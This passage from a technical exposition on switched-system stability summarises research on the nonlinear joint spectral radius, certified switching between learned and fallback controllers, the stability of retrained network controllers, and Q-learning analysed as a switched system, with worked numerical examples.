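For some nonlinear systems, a version of ρ still determines stability exactly. *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* (Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco, 2025) defines it for maps on a cone, such as the set of states with no negative coordinates. The maps must preserve order, so that increasing the input never decreases any output. They must also be subhomogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a factor above 1 multiplies the output by at most that factor.

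The size of a map f is the greatest length of f(x) over all x in the cone with length at most 1. As for matrices, the nonlinear ρ is the largest growth per step of the sizes of long compositions. Deidda and colleagues prove that every trajectory tends to zero exponentially at a common rate under arbitrary switching exactly when ρ is below 1. They also bound ρ from above and below using simpler maps that describe very small and very large states. They extend the invariant polytope algorithm to maps that scale exactly with their input.

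The class includes network layers that have nonnegative weights and biases and use common activation functions such as ReLUs. Part of the motivation comes from very deep networks, where each layer acts as one step and training determines the sequence of layers.

Saturation also preserves order and is subhomogeneous on nonnegative states. If A has no negative entries, σ(Ax) is at most Ax in every coordinate for these states, so the saturated system is stable whenever the linear one is. The converse holds because the two systems agree near the origin. Deciding whether such a system is stable therefore takes one eigenvalue computation, and the undecidable cases must have negative entries.

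Few feedback controllers fit this class, because a controller that corrects an error usually has to lower one quantity when another rises. Biases are also a problem, because the theorem is about convergence to zero. Repeatedly applying f(x) = 0.5x + 1 brings every starting value toward 2, but the map's nonlinear ρ is 1. Without biases, a ReLU with nonnegative weights and inputs has no effect, so the layer just multiplies by a matrix. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the linear theory for ReLU controllers that tend to zero.

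### Using a learned controller only once it is certified

The tests so far assume a known plant. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) studies learned controllers for an unknown one. The plant has several operating regimes, each linear with its own unknown matrices F and G, and noise disturbs the state at every step. An outside agent specifies the next regime, and the algorithm decides when to switch to it and which linear gain to use. One example is a doctor who has to give each drug enough time to work before changing a patient's treatment.

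Each regime has a fallback gain, known in advance to be stabilising, and a learned gain that the algorithm computes from data. On entering a regime, the algorithm uses the learned gain if

(n + c)^(1/2 − ζ) ≥ log(2dt/δ),

and the fallback otherwise. Here n is the number of steps spent in that regime so far, d is the number of state coordinates, t is the current step and δ is the accepted failure probability. The number ζ lies between 0 and 1/2, with 1/4 giving the best guarantee, and c is a constant that depends on known limits on the system. The gain then stays fixed until the next switch, and the algorithm uses the new data only afterwards.

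Early approval depends almost entirely on the constant c. With four coordinates, δ = 0.01 and ζ = 1/4, the condition at step 1,000 is that n + c be at least about 34,000. Since n cannot exceed 1,000, c must be at least about 33,000. A c that large requires an accurate initial estimate of the plant, so the algorithm cannot start with no knowledge of it. By the paper's formulas, if c is 33,000 and there is one actuator, the errors in the 20 unknown entries of F and G must have a root-sum-square of at most 0.31.

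Before leaving a regime, the algorithm also has to stay there for a minimum time. Its gain comes with a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx that falls by at least a share η per step, apart from noise. Let r be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P, and r′ the same ratio for the gain in the next regime. The minimum time is

max{1, log(r · r′/α) / (−log(1 − η))},

rounded up to a whole step, where α is a number below 1 that the designer chooses. Staying this long ensures that the expected squared length of the state at the next switch is at most α times its value at the last one, plus a fixed allowance for noise. If r and r′ are both 4, α is 0.5 and η is 0.2, the minimum is 16 steps. At η = 0.1 it is 33. The algorithm lowers η to allow for uncertainty about the plant, so a less certain gain has to act for longer.

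The same formula covers all four ways a learned or fallback gain can follow another, with the appropriate P for each. The gains don't need a common Lyapunov function, because the waiting time compensates for the change from one P to the next. The waiting time plays the same role as the five-step minimum that made the running pair stable at a = 0.7.

The guarantees hold with high probability. The learned gain stabilises its regime with probability at least 1 − 3δ, and the bound on the state holds with probability at least 1 − 6δ. The theorem assumes a stabilising fallback, a good initial estimate, zero-mean noise with a fixed, known variance, and known limits on the size of the plant's matrices and on the best achievable cost.

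The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can wait out the minimum time before switching. The algorithm chooses between the learned gain and the fallback only on entering a regime, based on the amount of data. A fallback that takes over as soon as an angle passes a limit could switch before the minimum time has passed, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues also bound the regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knows the plant and follows a similar waiting rule. For m regimes and N switches, the expected regret grows at most like m^(1/4) · N^(3/4) plus the number of "malignant" switches, up to logarithmic factors. A switch is malignant unless the old regime's optimal-cost matrix is at least as large as the new regime's. If the plant alternates between two regimes with different cost matrices, at least half the switches are malignant. The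 bound then grows at least in proportion to N, so it does not show that the extra cost per switch disappears with more data.

### If the learned part is a network, or keeps learning

The algorithm's certificate relies on the learned controller being a single gain. A network has a different gain for each activation pattern, so its Lyapunov function V would have to decrease under every pattern, at least on the states where that pattern occurs. This would have to hold for every plant compatible with the data. A method like that of Nishinaka and colleagues might find such a V. If it doesn't, the rule would leave the fallback in control, possibly forever, even if the system would be stable under the network.

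Retraining causes a separate problem because each update changes the closed-loop matrices, so a certificate for the old network need not hold for the new one. A bound on ρ computed from earlier samples does not carry over either, since those samples came from the old loop. Even if every version is stable, changing versions during operation is a form of switching. If training produced A at a = 0.7, then B, then A again, with an update at every step, the state would grow just as it does when two controllers alternate.

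One remedy is to wait after each update, as Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues do whenever the learned gain changes. Another is to keep one norm fixed and accept a new version only if all its matrices shrink that norm by at least a fixed factor. The accepted versions together then have ρ below 1, so switching among them in any order is stable. For a single gain and a quadratic norm, each check takes one eigenvalue computation, but a network needs one for every pattern. The second remedy can also reject good controllers. At a = 0.7, A and B cannot both pass under any norm, because the pair's ρ is above 1.

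A small update may not need a new check. At a = 0.6, A has Euclidean norm 0.971, so any change to the closed-loop matrix with norm below 0.029 keeps the norm below 1. For a network, the change must be this small for every pattern. Small updates can add up, so the engineer has to measure the total change since the last version that passed a full check.

The learning process can itself be a switched system. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and treats the action with the highest estimate as the best. With linear function approximation, each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, and learning adjusts the weights. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) shows that, apart from sampling noise, each update multiplies the error in the weights by a matrix. The greedy choice of actions determines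 which matrix, or which weighted average of matrices, applies. If ρ is below 1 for these matrices, the averaged updates converge exponentially to a unique solution. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because learning need not produce the worst sequence of matrices. In one example with a single situation and a single action, each update with step size s multiplies the error by 1 − 10s, so learning diverges at s = 0.5 but converges at s = 0.01. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) applies the same idea to target networks, which hold a copy of the weights fixed for several updates. If ρ is below 1 for a related method called projected Q-value iteration, and the step size is small enough, learning converges to the exact solution whenever the interval between copies is long enough.
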